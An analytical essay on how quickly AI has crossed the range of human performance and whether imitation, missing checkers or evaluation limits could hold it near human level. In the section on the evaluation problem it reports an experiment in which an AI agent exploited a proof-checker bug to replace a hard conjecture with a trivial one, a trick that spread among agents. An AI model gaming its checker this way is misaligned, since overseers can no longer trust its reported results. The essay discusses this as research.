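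Among the older cases, machines crossed the range of human performance fastest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where they took from 2012 to 2015. A contestant makes five guesses about what a picture shows and scores if one is right. Five people tried the task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median accuracy was 81%. AlexNet, a neural network, had already passed that mark in 2012 with an accuracy of 84.7%. The better of two trained annotators reached 94.9%, and another network reached 95.5% in 2015.

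Progress did not speed up much once machines entered the human range. The best error rate fell by about a quarter a year between 2010 and 2012, and by about a third a year over the next three years. Machines crossed the human range quickly because the two human error rates were close together compared with the pace of progress. Much of the gain between 2010 and 2012 came at once, with AlexNet. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every team mislabelled at least a quarter of the pictures in 2010 and 2011, and without AlexNet the same would have been true in 2012.

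It is also doubtful whether machines had overtaken people at recognising images. ImageNet has many fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog, and someone who can describe a dog well may not know the name of its breed. Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* describes a later study that accepted several labels per picture and separated living things from objects. The median person then scored 99% and the best model 95%. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* reports that object-recognition models did well on the standard data sets but people outperformed them in real-world applications. So the three years are how long machines took to learn ImageNet's labels better than one diligent annotator.

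Machines took longer to master medical images. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with eye specialists at detecting a disease of the retina. The specialists caught 82% of cases on average and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. A 1996 program scored 88.4% and 83.5%, so it missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. Google's 2016 program reached 97.5% and 93.4%, matching eight specialists. Johnson puts the interval at about ten years, but those dates are twenty years apart. Not every later program did as well outside the laboratory. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of seven programs on 311,604 images from American veterans. The programs caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

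### Recent cases with a human baseline

More recently, AI has crossed the range of human performance in far less time. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests. On a sample of 20 problems, a computer science doctoral student who did not much like mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The best model at the time scored about 7% on the full set. Google's Minerva reached 50% in 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% in 2024. Models therefore covered most of the gap between the student and the medallist in roughly two years.

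The Olympiad itself is a harder test, and its problems are new every year, so the answers cannot have been in a model's training data. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. In 2025 a newer DeepMind system scored 35 and won gold. Gold medals go to roughly the top twelfth of contestants, so this result was far above the median person but still short of the best students, some of whom got full marks.

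These tests cannot show how far a machine has surpassed people. When a medallist gets 90%, a slightly better system and an immensely better one can both score close to 100%. A machine could beat the better ImageNet annotator by at most 5.1 percentage points, and it cannot outscore an Olympiad student who gets full marks. If scores level off near the maximum, that is no evidence that ability has stopped growing. Showing a large lead requires an open-ended measure, such as an Elo rating, the speed of a program or the amount of money raised.

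Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tests how much a model can speed up code that trains a small AI system. The company says a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In eleven months, the models' speed-up went from slightly below the skilled person's to about 13 times as large.

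That lead looks smaller when measured as running time saved. If the original code takes an hour, the person cuts it to 15 minutes, a saving of 75%, and Mythos Preview cuts it to just over one minute, a saving of 98%. But the model's code runs 13 times as fast as the person's, and that ratio is more useful to someone who wants to run as many experiments as possible on the same computer. However, Anthropic reported these results for its own models, and what a skilled person does in one working day is weak evidence of what the best programmer could do in a month. The figures show that the models passed one skilled person's level very quickly, but not when they passed the best programmer's.

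Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The scale they used leaves plenty of room for higher scores. But the result gives only an end point, so it can't be used to work out how long AI took to go from weak to superhuman at persuasion.

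### From particular tasks to general ability

AI Impacts infers from the older cases that general AI would also take some time to go from barely employable to at least the level of an AI researcher. But these cases are not a fair sample of tasks. AI Impacts concedes that most of its examples, and the ones it knows best, are board games. These have long records partly because people find them hard to master and programmers worked on them for decades. Computers overtook people at arithmetic so easily that there is little history to record. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* mentions some tasks on which machines crossed the human range quickly, but most were easy or narrow, and even backgammon took about two decades.

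Other kinds of selection make crossings look quicker. Companies choose which results to publish, and a 52-fold speed-up attracts more attention than a test on which a new model barely improved. Any list of finished crossings also leaves out tasks on which machines are still behind, such as household work for robots, and these may prove the slowest. For many tasks, there is also no data on the first interval. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* was meant to compare programs with beginners, average people and experts, but researchers had tested some programs only against experts.

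Records that cover only part of the human range can also mislead. On the quiz show Jeopardy, AI took two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level to beating the best player, which IBM's Watson did in 2011. AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least a decade, because the distance from beginner to champion is probably at least four times what AI covered in those years. The guess is reasonable, but it relies on the other games, so Jeopardy can't count as independent evidence that crossings are slow.

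Because practice accounts for much of the range of human skill in chess and Go, it might be fairer to start from what the median person could do after years of training. Suppose that is a chess rating of 2000. A program on a large computer was already rated 2040 in 1978, so progress from there to the level of the best human would still have taken 28 years, instead of 38.

Extending these results from narrow skills to general ability is harder to defend. AI Impacts argues that combining many narrow skills, each improving gradually and at a different time, would not make overall change much faster. If ten skills each took 20 years to cross the human range, and a new one started every three years, their average would take 47 years to cross it. This argument holds if each skill needs its own program, as in the older cases. But a single improvement in training a language model can raise its performance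 in mathematics, programming and persuasion together. The crossings could then overlap almost completely, and the average would move about as fast as a single skill.

Chess may also be a poor model for general AI because the two could gain differently from extra hardware. AI Impacts very roughly estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points in chess, compared with 30 to 60 for doubling a chess program's hardware. If general AI gained as much from extra hardware as brains seem to, it could cross the human range much faster than chess programs did. The estimate doesn't establish that it would, because it relies on a weak correlation between brain size and intelligence among people, which might not hold for a brain twice the normal size.

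Chess programs took decades to get from the level of a typical player to that of the best, but only about two more years to gain a clear lead. In Go, gaining the lead took months. This is some evidence that AI would not stay level with the best people for long. It is much weaker evidence that AI would soon be far beyond them, since a nine-in-ten score against one champion is a modest lead compared with outperforming a large group of experts. The gains also became slower in chess, which has the longest record since machines matched the best players.

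All these times also come from periods when research effort and computing power were growing. SSDF's leading program ran on a 4 MHz processor in 1984 and on a 1,200 MHz one in 2006. By AI Impacts' estimate for doublings of hardware, that 300-fold rise in clock speed would account for about 250 to 490 of the 1,271 rating points gained. Better programs also contributed a great deal. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament with a performance rating of 2898 while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Going from weak to superhuman would have taken longer if the hardware and the number of researchers had stayed at their starting levels.

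The level at which effort stays fixed also matters. Far more people and computing power go into AI research today than ever went into chess or Go, so a fixed effort at today's level could make in a few years the progress that took a handful of chess programmers decades, though it would be slower than if effort kept growing.

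## Whether anything would hold AI at the human level

Chess and Go programs surpassed the best human players soon after matching them. Human-level AI might stay at the human level for longer, particularly if it learned by imitating people. If the way developers built it limited it to human performance, going further would require a new method, and nobody could say in advance how much research that would take.

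### Extendible methods

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks AI would probably not stop at the human level. In *The Singularity* (2010), he distinguishes "AI", which is at least as intelligent as an average person, from "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. He argues that if people produce AI at all, they will use an extendible method, that they will soon be able to extend it, and that doing so will give them AI+. He thinks only a disaster or a decision not to go on would prevent this.

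An extendible method is one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. The last two steps follow from that definition, so the argument depends on whether the method that produces AI will be extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation, simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, has a similar problem. Once the simulation is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the brain it copies. By contrast, programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. If emulation did come first, Chalmers expects that experiments on emulated brains would help researchers find an extendible method.

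The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers, in a later reply to critics also titled *The Singularity*, answers that the step past human level needs only a small, finite extension. He doesn't expect any single method to reach AI++, his term for AI that is as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His argument for AI++ relies on better AI designing better AI, so that part doesn't apply if research effort is fixed.

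The argument depends mostly on the word "easily". Chess programming was an extendible method by any ordinary standard, yet programs took 38 years to get from a typical player's level to the best player's. Chalmers takes "soon after" to mean within decades, so even progress as slow as in chess would fit his premise. The premise could therefore be true even if a little further research would not take AI far beyond human level. His argument also needs AI to go from the average person's level to beyond the best person's, which is a small extension only if the human range is narrow.

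The argument is stronger against the view that AI will stop at the human level. Anyone who holds that view would have to believe that people are about as intelligent as anything could be, that no easy path leads from minds like ours to more intelligent ones, or that people's ability to create intelligence ends at exactly their own level. Chalmers finds none of this very plausible. It would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper bound on intelligence. Designs for minds can also vary in an enormous number of ways, so it is unlikely that none of these leads to greater intelligence. Unlike evolution, designers can jump to a promising design without passing through every intermediate one.

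### Limits that come from the body

Many of the limits on human thought are biological. A baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal, which limits the size of the brain, and an adult brain runs on about 20 watts. A computer can fill a warehouse and use as much power as a town. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 120 metres a second, while signals in a computer travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Most people can also keep only a handful of unrelated items in mind at once.

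Chalmers argues that surgically or genetically enhanced people would eventually fall behind machines because of the brain's speed and architecture. Genewein and colleagues point out that language models can already take in several books in seconds and memorise large parts of the internet, and that more computing power makes a machine think faster in a way no brain can match. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if you count groups of AI systems working together.

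This is good evidence that the human level is not a physical ceiling, but poor evidence that the next step would be quick, because the first human-level AI would already have most of these advantages. A system that reads a thousand times faster than a person but does most tasks no better than the median person must be much worse than people at something else, which its reading speed hasn't made up for. Only further growth in speed or memory would add anything new.

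Some of the limits may even have helped people. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that people have to form compact models of the world and of each other because they speak and listen so slowly compared with how much their brains process. A machine without this limit might never need such models, and so might never learn to form them. Training on human text does seem to give machines many human abstractions ready-made. Whether it also gives them the ability to make new ones is discussed below.

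### How much room there is above an expert

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala draws on studies of firefighters, chess players and others to argue that experts rely mostly on recognition. A firefighter sees a typical garage fire and knows immediately what to do. In an unfamiliar situation, the firefighter runs a mental simulation, for instance of where a rescue harness would press on someone's body. Sotala expects AI to need both pattern recognition and simulation, since neither people nor machines can calculate every possibility. He concludes that AI could improve substantially on people, and might master fields that are now too hard for them.

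Recognition comes from practice with feedback. Sotala cites a 1992 list by James Shanteau of professions whose experts perform well, including weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters, and of others whose experts perform badly, including clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right, while an intelligence analyst may face a different task each time and never find out. A machine could get far more practice than any forecaster, but in the analyst's job it would get as little feedback as the analyst does.

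Sotala also suggests that an expert's way of seeing a problem is in a sense optimal, because it picks out the smallest set of cues needed to decide what to do. Taken literally, this would mean that a machine could do little better at recognition. But using few cues is an advantage mainly for a brain that can attend to only a few things at once. A machine that can weigh thousands of weak cues need not be limited to the same set.

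His evidence on simulation comes from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a given date. The best participants, called "superforecasters", beat professional analysts who had access to classified data, even though they had no special knowledge of most of the subjects. The tournament used Brier scores. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives probability p to what then happens scores 2(1 − p)², so a perfect forecast scores 0 and always saying 50% scores 0.5.

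| Forecasters | Brier score | Equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Others, first year | 0.37 | 57% |
| Superforecasters, first year | 0.25 | 65% |
| Superforecasters, second year | 0.07 | 81% |

Some of the improvement between the years could reflect easier questions. Still, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than other forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Much of their advantage came from breaking a question into parts and asking what would have to happen for each answer to be right. So most people, including professionals, predicted far less accurately than the available information allowed. The tournament can't show how much better than the superforecasters a forecaster could be.

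Lawrence argues that errors in any model of the world grow so fast with the length of the forecast that extra intelligence soon stops helping. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather ten times as precisely would extend the useful forecast by only log₂(10) × 2, or about 6.6 days, and measuring it a hundred times as precisely would extend it by about 13. Politics may be even harder to predict. In an earlier study of long-range political forecasts, Tetlock found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, note that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and question whether anyone could have predicted how.

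Limits on prediction constrain people too, and they don't put people near the top of what is possible. In poker and war, good judgement helps even though nobody can predict any single outcome. For that reason Sotala doubts that these limits would restrict AI much. He also finds no substantial lower bound on how long AI would take to become superhuman, and regards even days or weeks as plausible, but the lack of a proof that it must take long is not evidence that it will be quick.

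### Learning from human text

A system that learned from people might still stop near their level, even if nothing about intelligence itself required it to.

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model gives a probability to each possible next word, and its penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. Suppose that in a collection of schoolwork, 80% of pupils correctly answer 7 × 8 with 56 and 20% write 54. A model that gives the answers those same probabilities has an average loss of 0.50. One that gives 99% to the correct answer and 1% to the wrong one has an average loss of 0.93. Training therefore pushes the model towards making the pupils' mistakes as often as they do. Even a model with more knowledge than the people who wrote its training text would get a lower loss by writing as they do.

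Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that, under some assumptions, a predictor trained on experts' answers can't beat the best expert. Suppose that k experts supply equal amounts of data and that expert i chooses answers with probabilities fᵢ. With unlimited data, the predictor with the lowest loss is the average of the experts, (f₁ + … + fₖ)/k. If each answer earns a fixed reward, this predictor's average reward is the mean of the experts' average rewards, which can't be greater than the highest of them.

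The proof applies only if answers are drawn in proportion to the probabilities the model predicts. A user can instead make the model give its most likely answer nearly every time, which is called sampling at a low temperature. This works like a majority vote among the people who supplied the data. On the multiplication question, the model would almost always answer 56, even though one pupil in five got it wrong.

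Such a vote can help a lot when experts know different things. Imagine three chess players who each know the best move in a different third of all positions and otherwise choose at random among ten moves. Each player is right 40% of the time. In any position, one player is sure of the best move and the other two each give it a 10% chance, so a model that averages the three gives it 40% and every other move about 7%. If the model samples moves in proportion to these probabilities, it plays no better than the players. At a low temperature, it picks the most probable move, which is always the best one.

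Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on real chess. They started with about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023, kept only those of players rated below a chosen limit, and trained small language models on them to predict the next move. The models were given the moves and result of each game as text, with no picture of the board, no rules and no ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five attempts.

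At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained only on games between players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first was therefore around 500 points above the best players in its data, which gives it an expected score of about 95% against them. The gain came mostly from a small share of positions, probably those in which a weak player would have made a losing blunder. But the model with a limit of 1500 did not get past 1500. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its less diverse data, which left fewer independent errors for voting to correct. Since the two successful models ended at about the same rating, the models' small size or the difficulty of playing without a board may also have limited them.

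The experiment shows a machine surpassing weak players, not the best ones. A vote can remove mistakes only if people make different ones. Where most people share a misconception, a model run at a low temperature repeats it every time. The model also can't produce a move that hardly anyone in the data would have considered.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds another way for imitators to surpass their sources. Besides averaging out errors and picking the right specialist for each question, a model can combine knowledge that was spread across several authors. If one paper reports that a drug blocks a certain protein and another that the protein causes a disease, a model trained on both might infer that the drug could treat the disease. This requires training data with wording varied enough, and enough examples of such combinations, that combining facts is simpler for the model than memorising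 them separately. The paper says its framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

Human writing also records things that no author worked out by thought alone, such as the results of experiments. A model can better predict the numbers in a table of measurements if it understands chemistry better than the chemist who had to run the experiment. Training a model to predict text therefore doesn't strictly limit it to the human level. But most of the improvement in prediction comes from copying ordinary human habits. Passages where it helps to know more than the author are rare, so a model may be slow to learn such knowledge from them.

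### Training against results

A developer can remove the human ceiling by changing what the training rewards. The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, the version of DeepMind's Go program that learned only by playing itself. It started with random moves and had no information about Go except the rules.

Its neural network looked at a position, gave each legal move a probability, and estimated who would win. Before each move, a search used these guesses to explore promising lines of play, and the move it chose was usually better than the network's first choice. When the game ended, the rules determined the winner. DeepMind then adjusted the network to bring its first choice closer to the search's result and its estimate closer to the actual outcome. The improved network made the next search better, and that search provided a better target for the next round of training.

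This training loop doesn't use human play, so nothing in it changes when the program reaches the human level. The program always faces an opponent about as strong as itself, and the standard for winning doesn't depend on how well people play. DeepMind reported that after three days of this training, the program won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. A similar network trained to imitate strong human players predicted their moves better but was worse at winning.

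Those three days required no further research. All the research had gone into the method, and going from beginner to superhuman then took only computing power. But the search was essential. According to Genewein and colleagues, there is some evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unselected output stop improving or get worse. The training data have to be better than what the model would have produced by itself, so something beyond the model's first guess, such as search, has to improve them.

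Developers now use a related method, reinforcement learning, on language models. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The program might compare a number with a known answer, run code against tests, or verify a formal proof. As in Go, the result doesn't depend on how a person would have solved the problem.

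The method stalls if the model never succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand tries, and it can learn from that success. If it succeeds only once in a million attempts, the chance falls to 0.1%. This problem did not arise for AlphaGo Zero, because one side wins every game of Go. A language model needs problems that get gradually harder, and somebody has to find or generate them.

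Many kinds of work have no such checker. No program can determine whether a company's strategy is wise or a research question is worth five years. Developers can ask people to rate the model's answers, or train another model to predict those ratings, but both methods depend on human judgement. This limits the model less than imitation does, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have given themselves. Once answers exceed what people can judge, though, training rewards whatever looks good to them. These are largely the same fields in which Shanteau found that human experts perform badly, and for much the same reason. A machine would have one advantage over the parole officer, since developers could train it on the outcomes of a million cases, but they would still have to wait for those outcomes.

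If the number of researchers stays fixed, the number of missing checkers matters a great deal. A few checkers could be enough if training on mathematics and programming also improves judgement in other fields, but if every field needs its own, the researchers would have to build them one after another.

### Two barriers that might remain

Genewein and colleagues discuss two obstacles of this kind between human-level AI and superintelligence. One is the "abstraction barrier", which their co-author Alexander Lerchner hypothesized. Present systems learn mainly from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. They may be very good at recombining these concepts but unable to form new ones from raw observations. Their superhuman results would then come only from speed and memory.

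To illustrate this, they imagine training a modern model on as much text as today, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton or later. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a milder test, in which an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s has to come up with general relativity. He said in 2025 that none could.

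The first test is too hard to be a good measure of human-level ability. No person before Newton arrived at general relativity either, and generations of scientists had to develop the ideas it needed. The median person never invents a concept that changes physics. Hassabis's version is fairer, but it compares AI with one of the best scientists who ever lived. An AI that failed it could still be superhuman at most tasks, so the abstraction barrier looks more like an obstacle to superintelligence than a limit that would hold AI at the level of ordinary people.

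If the barrier is real, it could also slow progress. New scientific concepts have to be tested in the physical world, and those tests must wait for chemical reactions to finish and organisms to grow. Genewein and colleagues reply that large groups of AI systems might far exceed the human level even if each system stayed near it, a possibility that depends mostly on computing power. They also suggest that systems that learn by acting in the world might overcome the barrier. Learning this way would probably be a change of method, and they regard such changes as almost impossible to forecast.

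The other obstacle is the "evaluation problem". To keep improving a system, developers need a measure that gives frequent feedback, covers general ability and still works once the system is better than people. No such measure exists. Systems soon reach the maximum scores on existing tests, and intense training exposes the flaws in any automatic scorer. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the agents began to struggle, one found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick quickly spread through the group. Some agents denounced it, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it.

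Genewein and colleagues see several partial remedies. AI systems could help human judges, write new tests for one another, or compete directly, which is how people measure chess programs that no human can beat. Developers could also set open-ended goals such as scientific progress, but successes would be rare and feedback slow. None of these methods yet covers general ability, and keeping such systems safe as they improve is also an unsolved problem.

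I think the evaluation problem is a stronger objection to the claim than the abstraction barrier, because it applies to ordinary work. But it wouldn't stop progress abruptly at the human level. Judges can still tell good work from bad most of the time when a system is only slightly better than they are, especially if they have longer to check an answer than the system took to produce it. Their judgement would become less useful as the gap grew. This suggests that progress would slow somewhere above the human level in fields without a checker, but continue in fields that have one.

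### Language models and new mathematics

People disagree about whether language models can repeat what AlphaGo Zero did. In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that there were "no signs" that they were on a path like AlphaGo's. He argues that the systems that went furthest beyond people trained in environments that contained nothing but their task. AI research and software engineering are not closed in this way, and their results are harder to verify.

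He also thinks fast-rising test scores are misleading. Laboratories treat the popular tests as targets and pay for new training data that look almost identical to the questions, so a score that rises from near zero to near perfect in 18 months may mean only that developers have focused on that test. In his view, AI gets better at tasks that people already know how to define. He expected it to become far better than people at completing a coding task or finding a bug, but not intelligent enough to transform whole fields. He mentions that people in the field were then often asking why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not made a single discovery with it.

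Mathematics in 2026 is a good test of whether anything holds AI at the human level, because no laboratory can buy training data containing the answer to an unsolved problem. Genewein and colleagues mention several results that AI systems produced that year. Some are better established than others, depending largely on whether there is a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the one before.

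Genewein and colleagues cite a proposed proof, formalised in Lean, concerning the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. They also cite several hundred mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI says the results without a formal proof could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026).

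Other results are less certain. Anthropic's Claude and a system from OpenAI have both produced what Genewein and colleagues call candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponentially longer to solve as they grow. These refutations are only candidates, so nobody should yet treat the hypothesis as false. OpenAI also claims to have proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. This remains a claim until other mathematicians accept the proof or a computer checks it.

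Lean can confirm that a formal proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but people still have to check that the statement matches the conjecture mathematicians had in mind. The agents at the simulated conference cheated at this step by changing the problem. But reading a one-page statement is much easier than reading a hundred-page proof, so the formally checked results deserve far more confidence than the rest.

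If even a few of the checked results hold up, Lambert was wrong to see no signs of an AlphaGo-like path, at least in mathematics. A system that settles an open question has done something that the people who worked on the question had not, and it can't have copied the answer from them. But it isn't necessarily better than the best mathematician across the subject. OpenAI may have tried thousands of problems and published those its model solved, whereas a mathematician chooses a few and spends years on them. Research has no rating scale on which to compare the two.

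His explanation has held up better than his forecast. Mathematics is the part of research that most resembles Go, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. Given his emphasis on checkers, he should have expected AI to succeed there. That success shows that language models can go beyond their human data when they have a reliable checker, but it doesn't show how they would do without one. The persuasion experiment of June 2026, in which AI did better than debate champions, is harder for his explanation to account for, because a conversation with a stranger is not a closed world. Even so, researchers could measure persuasion by counting the donations afterwards, whereas much other work has no measurable outcome.

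Automated proofs of new theorems don't settle the question of the abstraction barrier either. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas in new ways, making discoveries within an existing framework, and creating a new framework. They place the proofs mostly in the first two categories, along with the move that astonished expert commentators in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. In each case people had supplied the framework, either the rules of Go or the statement of the conjecture. Human mathematicians also decide which conjectures are worth proving, and they often take decades to find out whether they chose well, which is far too slow to serve as a training signal.

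## What more computing power adds when no new insight is found

If researchers ran out of ideas once AI reached human level, developers could still buy more chips. They could use the extra computing power to make a system think faster, run more copies of it, give it more time on each problem, train a larger model with the same method, or let the copies learn from one another's experience.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of another chapter of Bostrom's book, distinguishes three ways to be more intelligent than a person. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do at all. More chips can clearly make a system faster or run more copies of it, but it is much less clear that they make its thinking better.

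### Faster thinking

Speed helps with almost any thinking task. In the reading group's example, someone working ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one person would. Speed also helps when work can't be divided because each step depends on the one before.

Faster thinking helps less when part of a project is spent waiting. If a project is 80% thinking and 20% waiting for experiments, thinking ten times as fast makes the project about 3.6 times as fast, and no further increase in thinking speed can make it more than five times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore predicts that abundant AI labour will speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development.

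A developer with twice as many chips can easily run twice as many copies of a language model, but usually can't make one copy think twice as fast. This is because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it.

### Many attempts at the same problem

The simplest use for extra copies is to give them all the same problem and keep the best answer. *OptScale* (2025) treats the scores of the answers as random draws from a distribution. If F(x) is the chance that one attempt scores below x, the chance that all N attempts score below x is F(x)^N. When the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts therefore raises the best score by less than the previous one did.

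These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that someone can reliably pick out the best. In practice, copies of one model share its misconceptions, so their answers to a problem tend to be good or bad together. If half of the variance in quality is shared, the gain falls to about 70% (√0.5) of its original size. If the scores used to pick the best attempt have a correlation of only 0.5 with the real differences in quality between attempts, the gain halves.

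| Attempts | Independent, perfect judge | Half the variation shared | Judge with a correlation of 0.5 | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

With both problems, 10,000 attempts gain less than ten attempts would under ideal conditions. The gain is also measured in units of the spread between one system's attempts, which may be much smaller than the spread between people. A thousand attempts at choosing a chess move by a median player would include some very good moves, but a thousand attempts at a theory of gravity by someone who knows no physics would probably not include a useful one.

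For problems with a right answer, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success in each. At p = 10%, ten attempts raise the chance to 65% and fifty to 99.5%. Extra attempts add little if p is tiny or already close to one.

*FineVerify* (2026) shows how far a real system falls short of the formula. It tested an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as a search engine) on hard research questions. The agent got 49.5% right with one attempt. With 16 attempts and a checker that compared each answer with the evidence on smaller sub-questions, it got 70.0%. If each attempt had independently had a 49.5% chance of being right and the checker had been perfect, the score would have been over 99.9%. Some questions were presumably too hard for nearly every attempt, and the checker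 must have made mistakes. Choosing the most common answer barely helped, because many wrong answers were plausible.

### Longer thinking on each problem

A system can also use the extra computing power for one long attempt, in which it checks and revises its work. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compared this approach with making separate attempts at competitive programming problems. Repeated revision scored higher at every token budget. At 160,000 tokens per problem, for example, it scored about 0.49 against 0.45. Separate attempts finish sooner because they run at the same time. The best results came from combining the approaches, with up to 16 attempts and 16 rounds of revision in each, and performance kept improving up to 7.6 million tokens per problem.

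*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four sets of tasks, using from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept finding better solutions, but their ratings eventually rose by at most a constant amount for each tenfold increase in tokens. After a certain point, an agent gained no more from continuing than it would have from starting again independently, so its experience of the problem no longer gave it an advantage.

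In this study, independent attempts gain exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in tokens. This gain, though large by the standards of chess, follows from counting the attempts. If one side makes ten times as many attempts as the other, it will have the best attempt overall ten times out of eleven, and a 400-point lead means an expected score of ten out of eleven. This would be true even if the best solution were only slightly better than the next. The study therefore shows that long thinking keeps producing better solutions, but its ratings don't measure how much better they are.

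### Groups of agents

Copies can also divide up a problem and talk to one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, giving groups the same total computing budget as single agents. On financial analysis, groups with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher on average than single agents (0.631 against 0.349). One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. On a planning task that involved crafting objects in a game, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of group, the difference was close to zero.

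The planning task shows why a group of agents can do worse than one. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. In a group, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting, although only the third job was necessary. Kim and colleagues also estimate that agents working separately, with nobody checking their results, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work. Groups tended not to help where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

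This study is a harsh test of extra hardware because each group had to split a fixed budget among its members. A developer who buys more chips can add agents without reducing the others' shares. But in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), total token use was allowed to grow with the number of agents, all copies of one model, and performance still rose to a peak and then fell. Token use grew with the square of the number of agents, as one would expect if every agent exchanges messages with every other, since 10 agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500. Accuracy on abstract algebra and formal logic fell as agents were added. One older model, Llama 3.1 70B, lost 27% when the number of agents rose from one to eight.

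*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why adding more agents has limits. Suppose N agents each send a report of m tokens to a coordinator that can read W tokens at a time. The coordinator can read every report at once only if Nm is no greater than W. If it can read a million tokens and each report is 2,000 tokens long, it can handle at most 500 agents. Adding layers of intermediate coordinators avoids this limit, but each layer loses information. And if the agents make the same mistakes, combining more of their reports doesn't remove those mistakes.

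Better organisation raises the limit on what more computing power adds. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) split 100 agents into teams and let them cooperate only within their own team. The best team size was more than one agent but fewer than 100. When agents worked alone, adding more after the first few helped little, since 20 agents achieved between 60% and 94% of the gain from about 100. The simple calculation based on the normal distribution predicts about 74%, so it is a fair guide here. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent added about twice as much to the score when the agents worked in teams as when they worked alone.

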